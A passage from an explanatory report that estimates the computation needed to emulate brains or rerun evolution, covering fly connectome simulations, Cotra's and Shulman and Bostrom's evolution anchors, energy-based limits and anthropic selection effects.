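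Some of the model's mistakes can be traced to particular simplifications. In live flies, neurons called Phantom trigger feeding. Phantom seems to be inhibitory, and Shiu and colleagues suspect that it triggers feeding by silencing another inhibitory neuron, which frees the feeding circuit to act. This can't happen in the model, where the other neuron is already silent. Another type, Usnea, strongly affects feeding in live flies but has almost no effect in the model. The team suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. When they suppressed a gene in Usnea that flies need for processing neuropeptides, the flies behaved as they do when Usnea is silent. A program that omits neuropeptides gets this neuron wrong, even if Carlsmith is right that including them would add little computation.

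A model can also predict activity without a wiring map. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching videos. With a little extra training, this "digital twin" could predict the responses of new mice. It could also predict responses to kinds of image that were absent from its training, such as moving dots. Its units don't correspond to individual neurons. The result suggests that simple artificial units can capture much of what the visual cortex does with an image, regardless of what happens inside its cells. However, the model covers only part of the brain, and predicting neural responses to a video falls far short of deciding what the mouse should do next.

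### Reproducing behaviour

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their wiring in 1986. But Stephen Larson of OpenWorm, a project to simulate the animal, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the behaviour the worm's nervous system produces. Models have since improved. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations that include the worm's body and surroundings now reproduce several basic behaviours, but not its full repertoire.

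A lack of computing power can't explain the slow progress on the worm. Even if each neuron needed 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, as the seven-layer network does, the worm would need only 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is 6% of what a V100 chip can do. The wiring map may leave out too much for anyone to set up even a simple model correctly, or the worm's neurons may do something that simple models can't. The slow progress doesn't show which, so it isn't clear evidence against simple neuron models, but it does show that knowing which neurons connect to which is not enough. Schons thinks it is a mistake to judge the field by its early years, because researchers now have complete wiring maps of insect brains and much richer recordings.

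In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected Shiu's model of the fly brain to a simulated body with 87 joints. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the simulated fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends sensory signals from the body to the brain and commands from the brain to the body.

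The brain model controls less of the fly's movement than the video suggests. Eon's programmers trained separate controllers to move the legs as real flies do. The brain model steers these controllers through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a fly's brain, and the programmers chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. It also acknowledges that the fly's visual system is "decorative" for now, and that the demonstration doesn't prove that wiring alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour.

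Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington showed that a simulated fly's ability to walk is weak evidence that its brain model is accurate. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that they connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a fly's body and got the body to walk using reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, said that any random network might walk if someone connected it to the body in the way Eon did. Shiu, now head of engineering at Eon, accepted that the fly was "not a full blown copy".

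In the 2024 study, shuffling the connections almost abolished the response to sugar. A simulated embodied fly would be convincing only if it failed in the same way when its builders shuffled its brain's connections, because a network that can walk with the wrong wiring got that ability from training.

### From a fly to a person

A simulated fly made of point neurons that did everything a fly does would refute the view that no animal's behaviour can survive such a drastic simplification. Learning is the main reason to hesitate before extending that result to people, even though a person has nearly 700,000 times as many neurons as Shiu's model. The 2024 model handles feeding and grooming, which are largely fixed responses that its wiring already contains, and it doesn't learn. A newborn's brain has to acquire language and skills over many years, so a human simulation needs the right rules for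 changing its synapses, and a model whose synapses never change can't test those rules.

Neurons also differ in complexity, even between mammals. In *FCI neuron TCNs*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026) trained the same three-layer network to copy each of 24 detailed neuron models, and scored a neuron as more complex the worse the network copied it. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, an earlier account of this work, found that human pyramidal cells were significantly more complex than those of rats, mainly because of the area and branching of their dendrites and the density and behaviour of their NMDA receptors. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that one modelled human cell could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once in its dendrites, compared with 14 in a rat's.

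This doesn't show that a human brain needs complicated simulated neurons to think, because the score measures how hard a cell is to predict, and Carlsmith's hurricane is also hard to predict. But dendrites, which point neurons lack, are more elaborate in humans than in the animals researchers can test most thoroughly.

### What researchers can't yet measure

Most wiring maps come from electron microscope images, which show where synapses are but not which receptors they have or which ion channels are in a cell's membrane. These receptors and channels help determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a cell fires. Shiu and colleagues therefore had to assume that every synapse was equally strong and that every neuron worked alike.

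Recording the neurons would help fill these gaps, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The closest attempts covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons, usually too slowly to catch individual spikes. In the mouse, the limit is about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. Researchers also very rarely have both a wiring map and recordings from the same animal.

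Recordings alone may not be enough either. If two neurons always fire together just before a third, a recording can't show which of them drives it. An experimenter has to switch one off and see whether the third still fires, then repeat such tests throughout the brain. For these reasons, the *Press & Media* page of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 names data as the bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

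The cost of mapping a brain's wiring has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse's brain would cost $200 to $300 million, and having people correct the computer's tracing of its neurons would cost another $7 to $21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues say newer software can bring the cost of correction down to about the cost of imaging. They expect recording brain activity to remain much harder than mapping, because it requires a living brain, which can't be kept under a microscope for years as a dead one can.

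Even with complete data, researchers might not know which details to leave out. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors. They used a simulation of the chip running three video games, which let them record everything. When they removed the transistors one at a time, they found some that stopped *Donkey Kong* from starting but didn't affect the other games. These transistors do simple, general operations that the other games happened not to use at that point, but they could easily be mistaken for transistors specialised for *Donkey Kong*. Other standard methods found patterns in the chip's activity that looked like those in brain data, but none revealed how the chip processes information.

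A type of cell may matter for some tasks even if silencing it has no effect on the few behaviours tested in an experiment. A simplified brain simulation that left it out would then fail only when someone tried one of those tasks.

But the chip was also copied successfully. Enthusiasts had photographed its surface, worked out the wiring and simulated every transistor as a switch, and the simulated chip played the games. They could do this without understanding the games' programs, though they needed to know how a transistor behaves. Engineers could tell them that, and one simple rule covered thousands of transistors. Nobody can yet supply such a rule for neurons, or the strengths of a human brain's synapses.

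The missing measurements are a bigger obstacle to copying a brain than to creating AI, because many different settings might produce human-level performance. Carlsmith gives the example of a circuit of about 30 neurons that produces rhythms in a crab's stomach. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell model of such a circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce nearly the same rhythm. Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, cautions that the real one also switches smoothly between rhythms, which most models can't do.

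If many settings work, researchers could look for one by training the simulation instead of measuring a brain. Eon used a model of the fly's visual system that was made this way. Its builders took the connections from the wiring map and trained the network on a visual task, and it then predicted the activity of real neurons. For a human brain, with at least 10^14 synapses, training might take far more computation than running the finished network, and an upper bound would have to include that computation.

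## Rerunning evolution on a computer

Rerunning evolution would not require the measurements that make a brain so hard to copy, such as how strong each synapse is and what rule changes it. The search would find working values by trial and error, as natural selection did, but it would take a great deal of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much in 2012, as did Cotra in 2020. Both estimates add up the operations that animals' nervous systems have performed.

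### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom first set aside most of what evolution did. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy, although evolving those molecules may account for much of the selection that has taken place on Earth. If the ideas that matter for AI are in the structure of nervous systems, the relevant history is less than a billion years long and involves far fewer organisms. About 10^19 insects are alive today, compared with about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells.

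A program that evolves creatures spends most of its computation on testing them, because testing a creature's intelligence requires running its brain as it develops, learns and acts. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons instead of animals. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, a fruit fly about 100,000, and many smaller insects only a few thousand. If every insect had as many as a fruit fly, the world's insects would have 10^24 neurons in total. They multiply this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans add little to this, since the people alive before farming had fewer than 10^18 neurons in total.

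They then imagine a computer that gets through a billion years of evolution in one year, so it has to run a billion times faster than life:

FLOP/s needed = 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron.

The last factor depends on how detailed each simulated neuron is. The table gives the speed for each level of detail and the total computation over the year (about 3 × 10^7 seconds).

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
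|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 1,200,000 | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neurons with many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper figure agrees with their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too low. It would be correct only if simulating each neuron took just one operation every 17 minutes.

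The slip makes their conclusion look weaker than it is. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and they assumed that computers would become ten times faster every 6.7 years, reaching about 10^31 FLOP/s after a century. They wrote that even a century of such progress would not be enough. This is barely true for the range they printed, but with the corrected range, the computer would still be at least a thousand times too slow.

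### Counting worms

Cotra's estimate uses animals much simpler than flies. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her derivation:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

The animals are nematodes, tiny worms such as *C. elegans*. Cotra took their number from a survey that put it between 10^20 and 10^22. If each worm's nervous system performs about 10,000 FLOP/s, together they perform 10^25. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each would perform nearly as much, 7 × 10^24, but there have been billions of people only very recently. Tiny animals have probably been about as numerous as they are now for most of the time since nervous systems appeared, so Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode. Nervous systems appeared around 600 million years ago, or about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she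 rounded to 10^16.

These choices are reasonable for a best guess, but several are too low for an upper bound. The rounding halves the time, and the number of worms could be ten times higher. The sum also leaves out insects. If each of the 10^24 insect neurons needed as much computation as one of a nematode's 302, insects would add another 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s, three times the figure for the worms. Correcting all of this raises the total to about 2.5 × 10^42 FLOP.

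With very simple neurons, Shulman and Bostrom estimate 3 × 10^44 FLOP, about 3,000 times Cotra's figure. They assume roughly 30 times as many neurons, 30 times as many FLOP/s per neuron, and a history three times as long. Disagreements about the number of animals and the length of history are fairly minor compared with the choice of neuron model, which alone changes Shulman and Bostrom's total by ten orders of magnitude. To rerun evolution, researchers wouldn't have to measure a brain, but they would still have to decide how much detail to simulate in each neuron.

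A rerun of evolution might work with simpler neurons than a copy of a brain would need, because the search could adapt the rest of the brain to whatever neurons the program supplied. But natural selection produced intelligence from real neurons, so its success doesn't guarantee that the same search would work with much simpler ones.

### What the evolution anchor claims

Cotra called the total of 10^41 FLOP her evolution anchor. It represents the hypothesis that training a transformative AI would take as much computation as all those nervous systems performed. She reasoned that people's designs and training methods should be "about as efficient as natural selection". Misha Yagudin, who discussed the report with Sempere, found it unclear whether this meant literally simulating evolution.

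If engineers literally rerun evolution, the estimate must include everything the program computes, including the world the creatures live in. If they use some other method that happens to be as efficient as natural selection, they may not need to simulate a world, but evolution's success doesn't prove that the method would work. Ahuja and Schmidt make a similar distinction in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a review they wrote for a 2023 mentorship programme. They point out that what it took evolution to produce human intelligence is a fact about the past, while what it would take people to do so by an evolution-like method depends on modern software.

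### Why a designed search could be cheaper

Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal reproduce, and the drawbacks of intelligence often outweigh its benefits. Shulman and Bostrom note that a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. When selection for intelligence is weak, an improvement spreads slowly, which delays the later improvements that build on it.

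Much of the selection also goes into contests unrelated to intelligence, such as the one between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that have always been fatal keep occurring, and evolution has no mechanism for using the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. A species can also get stuck with a design that every small change makes worse, even though a much better design exists. An engineer could avoid some of this waste by giving the creatures gradually harder intelligence tests.

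Cotra adds that natural populations are as large as their food supply allows, so they are probably much larger than an efficient search would need. Luck also strongly influences which animals survive, while an engineer could test creatures directly for the abilities that matter.

Engineers might use gradient descent instead of an evolutionary algorithm. Natural selection gets very little information from each life, mainly how many offspring the animal left, whereas gradient descent calculates how each connection in a network should change to improve the network's performance. Ahuja and Schmidt cite this advantage as a reason to expect people to need less computation than evolution did.

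Shulman and Bostrom think such savings could remove many orders of magnitude from the total, but they found no good way to estimate how many. They suggest it could be 5, 10 or 25. Starting from 3 × 10^44 FLOP, a saving of five orders of magnitude leaves 3 × 10^39, which is still enormous. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude leaves 3 × 10^19, which a single V100 chip could do in about three days. The savings are therefore too uncertain for the count to give a useful best guess.

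An upper bound can safely ignore these savings, but it has to include every cost of the rerun.

### The missing world

Sempere objects that Cotra's figure includes the computation needed to simulate the creatures' neurons but not their surroundings. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, so the program has to simulate the surroundings too. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, needed a simulated board as well as a network to choose the moves. Simulating a Go board takes very little computation, but simulating a planet could take a great deal.

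As a low example, Sempere uses the video game *Minecraft*, whose recommended hardware can perform about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Sempere considered this negligible next to the neurons, but that depends on how many creatures can share a world. If all of them live in one copy of the game, the cost is

5 × 10^11 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 5 × 10^27 FLOP,

which is trivial compared with 10^41. If each of the 10^21 worms needs a copy of its own, the cost is 5 × 10^48 FLOP, about 50 million times the cost of the neurons. One copy couldn't really hold 10^21 animals, and worms in the same patch of soil don't need separate worlds, so the cost of a *Minecraft*-like environment would be somewhere in between.

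Ahuja and Schmidt also considered a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere that ran on a Japanese supercomputer, the Earth Simulator. They multiplied the machine's top speed, 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, by 10^16 seconds to get 4 × 10^29 FLOP. As they acknowledge, this is too high, because the simulation ran faster than real time. It took about 25 minutes and 4 × 10^16 FLOP to simulate a day, so 10^16 seconds of simulated weather would take only about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is as little computation as one copy of *Minecraft* needs, but global weather models divide the air into blocks that are kilometres wide, so they don't provide an environment in which even a worm could find food.

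Kokotajlo replied under Sempere's post that a detailed world might fit within Cotra's total. Simulating the worms' neurons takes 10^25 FLOP for each simulated second, so using another 4 × 10^24 on the environment would not change the total much. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5 × 10^14 square metres, that is about 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre, or a high-end graphics card for every ten-by-ten-metre plot. Kokotajlo thought this was probably enough for a very detailed physics simulation.

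It seems less generous when divided among the worms. An average square metre would contain about two million of them, each with around 4,000 FLOP/s to simulate everything it touches. Kokotajlo calculated that giving every worm the computing power of a modest graphics card would raise the total by seven orders of magnitude, to about 10^48 FLOP, but he didn't think the worms mattered that much. If the original computing power went to the surroundings of ten billion human-sized creatures instead, each could have about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photorealistic detail.

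Sempere wasn't sure the world would divide neatly into plots, because creatures and objects would keep crossing between them. Kokotajlo had also suggested using less computation on empty areas, and Sempere worried that this would make it hard to keep the world consistent. Kokotajlo eventually agreed that simulating the environment might add a few orders of magnitude. He had thought of 10^41 as a loose upper bound, and said that anyone who relied on it more heavily should look more closely at how much computation the environment would need.

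Cotra had observed in her report that programs that play video games use about as much computation as the games themselves, so simulating the environment might only double the computation needed. She also noted that if creatures mainly need other creatures to interact with, the program already simulates those. But she was less sure that the pattern would hold in a rich world with complex physics. A commenter on Sempere's post pointed out that simple organisms also solve many problems without neurons, for instance with their immune systems. A count of neurons excludes these processes, so the simulated environment has to include them as well as the physical surroundings.

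### Artificial worlds

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that simulated creatures need anything like the natural world, and they think the most natural environment is unlikely to be the best one for evolving intelligence. In 2012, AI programs already worked in very abstract environments, such as symbolic mathematics and simple game tournaments. An engineer could design an environment that rewards abstract reasoning and general problem-solving, whereas nature often rewards fast instincts or sharp eyesight. Testing a creature's abilities well might also take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a whole lifetime.

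Engineers could avoid simulating an environment by putting the simulated brains into robots and letting them compete in the real world. But the robots would have to operate in real time, so repeating the important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

The case for artificial worlds is persuasive as a prediction about what engineers would do. Language models give it some support, since they are trained without a simulated world, but they learn from text that people wrote, and evolving worms would have nothing similar. Evolution's success is evidence about a search on the real Earth. If engineers replace the Earth with a series of puzzles, they need separate evidence that the search would still produce human-level intelligence, and nobody has run an evolutionary search anywhere near large enough to provide that evidence.

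Ahuja and Schmidt ran into this problem when they tried to quantify Sempere's objection. They spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve. Shrinking the planet would leave fewer habitats and animals, and so fewer mutations. Limiting the detail to what human senses can detect would leave out microbes, which affected human evolution without anyone seeing them. Skipping the long periods in which little changed would require knowing which periods mattered to intelligence. They gave up because each cut replaced facts about what evolution had needed with speculation, which they felt defeated the purpose of the evolution anchor.

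### Bodies and brain designs

Jennifer Lin's *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022) adds a requirement beyond a simulated environment. The creatures must have some kind of body, with senses and a way to act, because selection can only work on what a brain makes an animal do. Lin expects simulating worlds and bodies to be technically feasible, but says it could take up a significant share of the total computation.

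The program also needs a set of possible brain designs to search, and Lin thinks this is the harder problem. In nature, DNA and the growth of the embryo determine which brains are possible. A program that simulated both would need a lot of cell biology, which Cotra's figure leaves out. A program could use less computation by describing its networks with a simple code, but that code might not be able to describe anything as capable as a human brain. Lin points out that real brains combine signals that run forwards and backwards, follow more complicated rules than artificial networks do, and change their structure during an animal's life. She argues that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that includes brains and is small enough to search.

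Trying every design in a very large set would give a safe figure, but it would take far too much computation. As a rough calculation, suppose testing a design takes 10^24 FLOP, which is what a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would use in about 30 years. Then 10^41 FLOP is enough for 10^17 tests, which would cover every combination of only 56 yes-or-no choices, while the human genome has three billion letters.

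Evolution can't have tried every design. Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived, far too few to cover the possible genomes. Natural selection succeeded because small changes to a genome often produce animals that still work, some of them slightly better. Baum argued that the way genomes are organised helps the search, and that some of this organisation evolved before neurons did. If so, a count that begins with the first nervous systems leaves out work that engineers would have to repeat or replace.

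A commenter on Lin's review estimated that Lin saw about a 50% chance that the brain relies on some special design that a search would miss, while Cotra saw about a 10% chance. The commenter considered even 5% generous, given the history of AI progress, and attributed the difference to intuition. If Lin is right, adding computation to a badly designed search wouldn't help, because the search would never find a design that works.

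### Simulating the molecules

A program that simulated every molecule would avoid the need to choose a world, a body or a set of brain designs. The blogger Meandering Moose proposed this in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, arguing that it makes little sense to count only neurons. When a person learns, activity in the brain directly changes the brain. But evolution changes DNA, and an animal's thoughts affect the DNA of later generations only by affecting how many offspring it has. The same is true of its heart, its digestion and the weather, so neurons have no special role in evolution.

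Meandering Moose allowed 10^28 atoms for each of 10^10 people and multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment. At one FLOP per atom per second, this gives

10^28 × 10^10 × 10^6 × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP.

The post prints the answer as 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt take to be a typing error.

Even 10^60 FLOP is far too low for a real molecular simulation. Meandering Moose called one FLOP per atom per second a significant underestimate, and molecular dynamics needs about 10^18, because each simulated second takes 10^15 steps at roughly 1,000 FLOP per atom. The factor of a million for everything besides people has no stated basis, and it gives a total of 10^44 atoms, although the oceans alone contain about 10^47. Simulating just the oceans for 10^16 seconds would take about 10^81 FLOP. The simulation would also have to model chemistry in a way that takes more compute,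 because DNA can't copy itself if chemical bonds never break.

The molecular simulation needs 40 orders of magnitude more computation than Cotra's estimate. Nobody knows where between these extremes the simulated world would become too simple for evolution to produce intelligence. Meandering Moose didn't expect AI to need anything like 10^60 FLOP and concluded only that people should be less certain about when it will arrive.

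### The energy that reached the Earth

A planet can only do as much computation as its energy supply allows. The AI forecaster Ege Erdil used this to estimate evolution's computation without deciding what to simulate. As Ahuja and Schmidt report it, his calculation has these steps:

1. The Earth takes in and gives off about 4 × 10^24 joules a year.
2. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of outer space, takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules. The Earth's energy could therefore pay for about 10^47 erasures a year.
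3. The Earth's surface is actually at about 300 kelvin, so each erasure takes 100 times as much energy.
4. Each FLOP probably took evolution between 100 and 1,000 erasures.
5. Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy.
6. Only between a hundredth and a thousandth of the energy went into evolution.

The last four steps lower the figure by 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil chose 11, which leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, he wrote that a total of this size seems "sufficiently big to be safe".

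Most of the reduction comes from judgement. Sunlight delivers about 10^17 watts to the Earth, and nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds, so the basic physical limit at the Earth's temperature is

10^17 watts × 10^16 seconds ÷ (3 × 10^-21 joules) ≈ 3 × 10^53 erasures.

Erdil's total is more than eight orders of magnitude lower because of steps 4 to 6, none of which follows from Landauer's principle. Step 5 is especially disputed. A commenter on his post argued that brains are already close to the practical limit, because any real computer must spend most of its energy moving signals along wires. Without step 5, the total would rise to between 10^49 and 10^50 FLOP.

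Counting only the energy that living things could use gives a lower physical limit. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, put the sunlight available to the evolution of all living things at 5.7 × 10^30 joules over about 3.5 billion years. At the Landauer minimum, that energy would be enough for about 2 × 10^51 bit erasures. This estimate leaves out whatever the non-living environment contributed.

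Neither limit shows how much computation a rerun would take. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself, so a computer with the Earth's whole energy supply might still be unable to simulate the Earth. Winfield conjectures that any non-trivial simulation of a complex system takes more energy than the system itself. In his example, simulating a nematode's nervous system takes about 9 joules an hour, some 2,000 times as much as a real animal of about that size uses. But whether the conjecture holds depends on how detailed the simulation is. A computer can forecast a hurricane's path with a tiny fraction of the hurricane's energy, because the forecast ignores nearly everything that happens in the storm. The computation needed to rerun evolution likewise depends on how much detail the program can ignore.

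Winfield also estimated the energy for a designed search as E = gpe, where g is the number of generations, p the population size and e the energy needed to simulate and test one creature. He guessed e at about 10^17 joules for a creature with a human-sized brain. He then multiplied by a million to cover generations, populations, competing species and failed runs, and got about 200 years of the world's energy use. He calls the factor of a million very optimistic, and it is tiny compared with the 10^30 or more creatures in Baum's estimate. The result is therefore closer to a guess about a cleverly designed search than to a bound based on evolution.

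### Replacing the physical limit with a brain

Ahuja and Schmidt wanted a lower and more informative figure than Landauer's principle gives, so they assumed that the energy reaching the Earth powered no more computation per joule than the energy a human uses. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the Earth's energy by the energy a person uses for each FLOP. They report an upper bound of 6 × 10^40 FLOP when counting only the energy the brain uses and 2 × 10^40 when counting all the food a person eats, both slightly below Cotra's 10^41.

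These figures are much lower than the method should give. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. The Earth received about 10^33 joules over 10^16 seconds, so the estimate should be about 5 × 10^46 FLOP, nearly a million times the stated upper bound for the brain.

The likely reason is that Ahuja and Schmidt used too low an energy figure. Their best guesses, not their upper bounds, are 9 × 10^37 FLOP for the brain and 2 × 10^37 for the body. At 10^15 FLOP/s, both correspond to about 1.7 × 10^24 joules, which is less than a year of sunlight. They seem not to have multiplied by a billion years. They posted the work as a draft and warned that it might not be fully fact-checked.

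The assumption that the Earth computes as efficiently as a brain therefore accounts for a factor of about six million in the gap between the physical limit of 3 × 10^53 and their estimate of 6 × 10^40. The remaining factor of nearly a million has no basis in the method they describe.

The corrected figure of 5 × 10^46 FLOP is no longer a physical limit, because it depends on a biological assumption that could be false: that an average joule of sunlight did no more computation than a joule in a human brain. Landauer's principle, by contrast, applies to any system that erases information, whether or not it is alive. Ahuja and Schmidt still call the result a conservative upper limit.

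Their argument for the assumption is reasonable. About 29% of sunlight reflects back into space and the atmosphere absorbs another 23%, which means much of the energy never reaches a living thing. The energy that does reach life also has other uses. *Information—Thermodynamic Bounds on Planetary Biosphere Productivity and Their Observational Tests* (Turyshev, 2025) divides a planet's usable energy between keeping the environment habitable, driving metabolism and processing heritable information.

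But some living processes compute much more efficiently than brains seem to. Ribosomes, which every cell has, come fairly close to Landauer's limit. The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, states that the biosphere computes orders of magnitude more efficiently than supercomputers, even if one counts all the sunlight that reaches the Earth as its energy use. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s would also be several thousand times as efficient as the Fugaku supercomputer, so this comparison doesn't show whether the biosphere is more efficient than the brain. The comparison also includes operations such as copying DNA, which a rerun of evolution may not need to reproduce.

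The brain's efficiency is also uncertain. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) puts the brain's computing power at roughly 10^15 to 10^19 bits per second. For an upper bound on evolution's computation, the safe choice is the highest speed a brain could have, which is 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s under Carlsmith's limit from Landauer's principle. At that speed and 20 watts, 10^33 joules would allow about 3 × 10^53 FLOP, which equals the physical limit that Ahuja and Schmidt were trying to lower.

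## How luck and selection effects weaken the evolutionary bound

Even a full simulation of the Earth, with every molecule behaving realistically, might never produce anything intelligent. Because of chaos, it would follow a history that a planet like the Earth could have had, not the one the Earth actually had. Typical healthy brains can think, but nobody knows whether a typical planet like the Earth produces intelligent life.

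If intelligence arises on one life-bearing planet in N, engineers would need about N runs on average, each with different random events:

expected cost = N × cost of one run.

If each run has a 1 in N chance of success, the first success takes N runs on average. At Cotra's 10^41 FLOP per run, the expected compute is 10^42 FLOP if N is ten and 10^47 FLOP if N is a million. A 95% chance of at least one success requires about 3N runs.

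### Sonar and intelligence

We can't estimate N just by pointing out that intelligence evolved on Earth. Shulman explains why in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* by comparing intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we wouldn't expect to find it on Earth, so the fact that some animals have it is evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve. But anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve will find that it evolved on their own planet, however hard it is. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because only worlds with intelligence contain observers.

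Shulman and Bostrom describe an extreme case, which they call Hard Intelligence, in which workable designs for intelligence are so rare, and so hard to reach by small improvements, that only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000 ever produces human-level minds. Under Non-hard Intelligence, most planets with life produce them. In either case, every civilisation that evolves will find that intelligence arose on its own planet. If Hard Intelligence is true, rerunning evolution would take about 10^1041 FLOP, which is finite but far more than even a molecular simulation of the oceans would need.

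### God's Coin Toss

Whether our existence is evidence against Hard Intelligence depends on an unresolved question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom introduce it with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes up alone in a numbered room. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

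Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, the chance was only 1%. So

P(heads) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99%.

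The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails would create a hundred times as many people, so before you see your room number, you should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Your room number then favours heads by a hundred to one. The two factors cancel, so the chance of heads is 50%.

The same reasoning applies if we replace the coin with the difficulty of evolving intelligence. Under Non-hard Intelligence, about 10^1000 times as many planets produce observers like us, so someone who accepts SIA should favour it by that factor. Even if biologists found evidence favouring Hard Intelligence by a factor of a trillion trillion (10^24), Non-hard Intelligence would still be favoured by a factor of 10^976. But someone who accepts SSA with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, and who began with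 even odds, should keep them, because all of those beings find that intelligence evolved on their planet whichever hypothesis is true.

SIA would therefore preserve most of the evolutionary bound, though it doesn't imply that N is close to one. We live on a planet where intelligence took 4.5 billion years to appear, and we see no aliens. If intelligence were very common, an older civilisation might have settled the Earth before humans evolved, so fewer observers would be in our position. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under SIA intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

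SIA also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. For example, anyone who gives any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain that we live in one. Erdil, whose estimate of evolution's computation is based on the Earth's energy supply, doesn't think SIA is justifiable. A cautious upper bound shouldn't depend on SIA, so we have to judge the rest of the evidence under SSA.

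### Intelligence in other animals

SSA still lets us learn from anything that observers weren't bound to find. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth makes the higher figure a hundred times as likely as the lower one. Our ancestors were bound to have every trait that human intelligence requires, but, as with echolocation, no selection effect guarantees that other animal lineages would evolve those traits too.

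Some of them did, as Moravec argued in 1976 from octopuses and crows. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny worm-like creature, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles do, and they use tools. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have a sense of number and recognise themselves in mirrors. So complex learning, memory and tool use probably didn't take extraordinary luck to evolve from that worm-like ancestor. Shulman thinks this leaves three main possibilities:

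- Human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve once animals have nervous systems.
- There is a very unlikely step between the intelligence of crows or octopuses and that of humans.
- The worm-like ancestor happened to have an unusual kind of nervous system that later evolution could easily extend.

All these species inherited their nervous systems from a common ancestor, so the animal evidence can't rule out that the ancestor's evolution depended on luck. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, with very different structures, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had. If opsins had taken extraordinary luck to evolve, we couldn't tell from the number of eyes that evolved later.

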